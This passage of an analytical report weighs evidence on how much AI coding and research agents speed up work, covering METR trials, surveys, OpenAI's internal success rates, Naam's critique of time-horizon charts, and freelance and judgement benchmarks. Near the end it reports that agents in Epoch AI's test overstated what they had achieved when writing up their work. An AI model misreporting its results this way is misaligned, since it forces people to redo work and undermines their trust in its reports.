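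In the recordings, programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on tasks they knew well, because a programmer who has maintained a project for years can often see the fix at once, while the model has no access to the project's unwritten rules.

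The trial was small, but the result held when Becker and colleagues changed the statistical method and the measure of time. They found no sign that the programmers improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but they used artificial exercises such as building a basic web server. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their own result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time, and expected more reliable models to change the result even for experts.

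### The programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI this time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

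Both intervals include zero, and the returning programmers' interval slightly overlaps the one from the first trial. On their own, these figures suggest a change from a slowdown to a modest speed-up but do not prove it.

METR believes the true effect was probably larger. More programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost those who expected AI to help them most. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which presumably made people less willing to accept the rules.

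An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has eight jobs that take two hours each without AI and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 5% on the short jobs and reduces each long one to two hours. The total for all ten falls from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the programmer submits only the eight short jobs to the trial, the measured saving is 5%. METR thinks only a minority of jobs and programmers were missing, so the real bias may be much smaller.

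Some programmers in the trial also worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how much time the first job had taken. This problem will get worse as agents improve. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of the size of the gain, and began redesigning the study.

### Measurements from 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI, so no participant had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, so the gain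 on ordinary software work could be quite different. The result is still direct experimental evidence that a newer model helps people more than its recent predecessor.

Surveys give larger numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how AI had changed their work. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast, but the median estimate of the increase in their work's value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI to quickly build things they would not have bothered to make otherwise, such as an interactive chart. These tasks count as large time savings but add little value.

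Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed programmers down. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR inspected the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain and was confident that both had overstated it.

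METR (2026) also examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. The researcher treated these figures as a loose upper limit and thought the true gain was substantially lower.

A company benefits only if faster coding leads to more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that had adopted coding agents with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the number of completed tasks and projects barely rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, attracted more comments and more often ended in a request for changes, so the extra code piled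 up waiting for people to check it. The records include only a few months of work with the models released since November 2025.

Studies that seem to disagree often measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. They found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used about five. They concluded that the tools can help, but no simple answer holds in every setting.

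### The reported turning point of November 2025

Many programmers say that coding agents suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2025. Willison (2026) collects their accounts alongside his own and dates the change to November, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 appeared. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, said the new models kept correctly completing jobs that would have taken him months. Paul Ford, the former head of a software consultancy, found that he could finish side projects he had abandoned a decade earlier.

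Willison attributes the change to a small improvement that took the models past a threshold. This is plausible for jobs with many steps, where an agent that is slightly more reliable at each step finishes far more often, so users could experience a sudden change even if the models had improved steadily. Some users may also have been trying an agent properly for the first time.

The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of the time they have saved, but its programmers' jobs took only about one and a half times as long as they believed. If people who now report a threefold speed-up are wrong by the same factor, they are still working twice as fast. Nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same, but an error of that size could not lead someone to believe that a job took a few days when it really took months.

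Reports of finished work are also easier to check than reports of saved time. In December 2025 Willison used an OpenAI agent to translate a Python program into JavaScript in four and a half hours. The program reads web pages, and it already had a thorough set of tests that the translation could be checked against. Ford, by contrast, estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for a data conversion he did for fun. That estimate reflects his old business's prices and doesn't measure what the result was worth to him or his friend.

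Most of these examples are new programs or personal projects with no strict maintainer. METR's researchers had said in 2025 that AI might already save time on such work, so the accounts do not contradict their trial. The accounts are weaker evidence about old projects with a million lines of code, and the trial that covered some of those in late 2025 lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Those programmers gave up paid work rather than work without AI, which is itself evidence that it saves them time. However, they may have valued the ease of working with AI as much as the speed. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and some programmers in the first trial had liked AI because it made the work less tiring.

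## How much real work do agents finish without help?

In October 2026, agents working without help at OpenAI finished fewer than half of the jobs that would take a researcher two to four hours, but that was twice the share in March. Agents' success rate on paid freelance projects is also low but rising quickly. Work that depends on judgement is harder to assess, because agents rarely succeed at it and the few tests are too new to show a reliable trend.

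### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. On tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success without help varied greatly with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded on only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

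A researcher's request has no answer key, so OpenAI has to estimate whether the agent succeeded. According to its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system reviewed the sessions and classified the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can change the success rate considerably. If 30 of 100 sessions succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, the reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI used an updated method for the November figures, so they do not continue the September series.

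Unaided success is also a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. So if agents complete 15% of all four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, they complete more than 30% when tasks finished with human help are included.

Google DeepMind's October figure is that a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is a share of all code changes, whereas OpenAI counts only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The 88% could include both changes that an engineer half rewrote and changes for which the engineer gave one useful instruction. It shows how often the agents needed help, but not whether they were starting to need less, because there is no comparable figure for an earlier date.

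### Better agents or easier tasks?

Researchers decide which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents do well. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices could explain some of the improvement. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rises from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either job.

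OpenAI's September report gives some sign of such a shift. Between January and August, it found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs, which turned out to be the work they did best. But to explain the whole improvement, monitoring would have had to grow from none of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March to 41% of them in October, assuming agents still succeeded on 23% of everything else. The report also says that coding, the largest category in January, had grown since then.

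Researchers also hand over harder work as they come to trust agents, and OpenAI found that they were delegating more high-level and long tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another. This shift toward harder tasks could therefore have made the improvement look smaller than it was. OpenAI could settle the question by giving the March and October agents the same sample of tasks.

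The agents also had more resources. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October. EconoTimes reports that more activity, more expensive models and changes to the harness could all have contributed to the increase. The success rates therefore reflect all the resources researchers had, not only the underlying model.

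An agent with a 46% success rate can still save a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the whole task. The average time with the agent is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2 hours 7 minutes, which saves 53 minutes. The agent is worth using as long as checking takes less than 0.46 × 3 hours, or 83 minutes. At March's 23% success rate, the limit would have been 41 minutes.

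OpenAI's researchers value their agents. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. OpenAI measured an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, but as The Rundown AI notes, running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results.

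### Naam's case against the charts

The author and investor Naam used these internal figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimated how long a task each company's agents can complete 80% of the time in real work, and compared this with the 80% time horizon that benchmark scores would predict for its model. The predicted horizon was 33 times his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times his estimate for Google. For the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

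Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones that employees face, even in computer science. He thinks METR and the forecasters did their best before companies published data on real work, but that they should now change their forecasts.

His comparison starts from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Converting ECI scores into time horizons requires models with both measurements, and two models are enough for a rough estimate. GPT-4o has an ECI of 128 and a 50% horizon of about five minutes, while GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 214 minutes on the same tasks. The 22-point rise corresponds to about 5.4 doublings of the horizon, or about one for every four points. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by 14 points a year, and at that rate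 the horizon would double about every three and a half months. The same approach works for 80% horizons.

OpenAI's published success rates also allow a check on the other half of the comparison, using the same kind of curve that METR fits to its own results. The middle of the two-to-four-hour band, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2.8 hours, and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 5.7. Fitting the curve through these two points gives:

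| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure agrees with the adjusted 16 minutes that Faisal reports from Naam's analysis. In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. OpenAI's agents in October 2026 were therefore about as successful on real work as GPT-5 had been on METR's tasks 14 months earlier. The gap is large, but it sounds less dramatic as a 14-month delay than as a factor of 33.

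The table also explains Naam's claim that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. The implied 80% horizon barely rose between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length. The internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown nearly fourfold over the same period, so agents improved more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, but not dramatically so.

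The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is also far below the two-to-eight-hour range of the data used here. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the same calculation would give 28 minutes. A slightly worse result on long tasks would therefore have made agents look much better on short ones. With only these two bands, the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the results, and more data on short tasks would make it more reliable.

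### Is the gap as large as it looks?

According to Naam's article, critics have replied that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible.

The choice of index cannot explain most of the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so by the rough conversion above, the ECI would have to overrate OpenAI's model by about 20 points to explain the whole gap. That is nearly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The gap also appears without the ECI. METR directly measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a 40-hour working week, which is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal results.

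Problems with time horizons themselves have a larger effect. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than its 2-minute tasks. If that also holds for real work, a small improvement would raise an agent's horizon from 16 minutes to 30, which would nearly halve the gap. Errors in METR's human times could also change every horizon by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, making the gap smaller or larger.

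The reply about Anthropic does not apply to the main ratios, 33 and 41, because they compare each company's internal results with its own model's score. Another company's lead could affect only Naam's larger ratios, 133 and 177, which start from the best model on 1 September.

Anthropic's published evidence about its own work is also hard to compare. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is looser than OpenAI's standard of unaided success. The measure weights tasks by how long people work on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The increase is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how long a task Claude can reliably finish alone. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible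 for a company that expects AI to speed up its own development.

The impossible tasks deserve more weight. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist, or to repair a program on a machine the agent cannot reach. METR's measurements include few failures on impossible tasks, because people have completed most of the tasks it uses. Impossible tasks particularly affect an 80% horizon, because if a fifth of all requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can succeed only 80% of the time.

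Dividing OpenAI's October success rates by the share of tasks that are possible gives the agents' success on those tasks. The next table refits the curve on that basis, assuming that impossible tasks are equally common in both bands. It compares the result with the benchmark prediction of about 8.8 hours, which is 33 times 16 minutes:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the others | Size of the gap |
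|---|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes | 33-fold |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 20-fold |
| 20% | 44 minutes | 12-fold |
| 30% | 1 hour 17 minutes | 7-fold |

The true share of impossible tasks is unlikely to be much above 30%. In OpenAI's September data, agents had help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. If that proportion was the same in October, when agents completed 35% alone, they completed at least 70% in total. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

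The two measures may also differ in whose time they estimate. METR times contractors who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates are for people who know its systems, OpenAI would rate the same job as a much shorter task than METR would. A sixfold difference, like the one in the page counter example, could explain nearly the whole gap when combined with the effect of impossible tasks.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of nine hours doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with a day's work. But his ratio of 33 is much weaker evidence about the models' ability, because it combines real failures with impossible requests, mixes different ways of timing people, and depends on an 80% threshold that can barely be estimated from the available data.

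### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) avoids one of these problems by giving every agent the same projects. Clients had paid freelancers to do these projects, and many involve design or animation rather than programming. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its result to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent scored 2.5% on the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better choices about what to delegate cannot explain this rise, though they might explain the one at OpenAI. Developers also cannot train a model for these projects simply by rewarding it when tests pass, because the result has to satisfy a human judge. The index is therefore some of the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond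 code that can be checked automatically.

Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. A client could not know in advance which ones, so they would have to inspect every result. But an agent could match human professionals without scoring 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, the judges would presumably prefer the first one's work on some of them.

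A freelance project is also easier to hand over than much of the work inside a company, because the client has to explain it in a brief for an outsider. A researcher's request to a colleague can depend on last month's failed experiment, the quirks of a particular system or an aim that nobody has written down. Agents could therefore become good at freelance projects well before they can replace the employee who writes the briefs.

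### Work that needs judgement

Reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where people disagree about what counts as success or have to wait months to recognise it. A researcher who chooses a new direction, for example, may not learn for a year whether the choice was good. Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks of this kind in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and in the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

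Designing an evaluation requires many decisions that no program can check. The designer has to choose tasks that represent the ability being measured, write scoring rules that accept every good answer, and foresee how a model might pass without doing the work. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though skilled people also make mistakes in design, as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show. The models also did worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments.

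The designs improved. A year earlier, METR rated the models' work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Even the newer designs were not worth using, so a count of useful designs would have been zero and would not have shown the improvement.

The ratings do not show how fast models are improving, however, because nobody knows whether the gap between "clearly below" and "borderline" is larger or smaller than the gap that remains. METR also has only a few judgement tasks, as Faisal notes. With so few, seeing no successes is weak evidence about the true success rate. A model that produced a useful design in 10% of attempts would still have about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was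 not surprised that models fell short on them.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested another part of research, inventing a new method. It asked two models to improve on an existing way of training AI and compared their results with a recent human method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had saved 40 hours of training, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have saved six hours and Claude Fable 5's about 50 minutes. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, so a lack of money to try more than one or two ideas does not explain their low results.

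The agents also overstated what they had achieved when they wrote up their work. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, because someone then has to repeat the work to find out whether it succeeded. In the three-hour example, the agent stops saving time once checking takes longer than about 83 minutes, and repeating a large experiment can take days.

Even good results can need a lot of checking. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A proof checker such as Lean would reject a formal proof with an error like that. There is no such checker for a new training method or a proposed evaluation, so people have to find the mistakes.

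Interviews at OpenAI provide weak evidence that agents have begun to contribute ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The researchers were recalling a small sample of ideas, and "helped" could mean anything from doing a useful calculation to supplying the central insight. Epoch AI's test is better controlled, but it used models older than both of these.

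Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which came closer to the human method but did not fully solve the task. The method was already in their training data, so their higher scores do not show that they are better at inventing methods. A fair comparison would need a discovery too recent to be in any model's training data, and researchers would have to find a new one each time they repeated the test.
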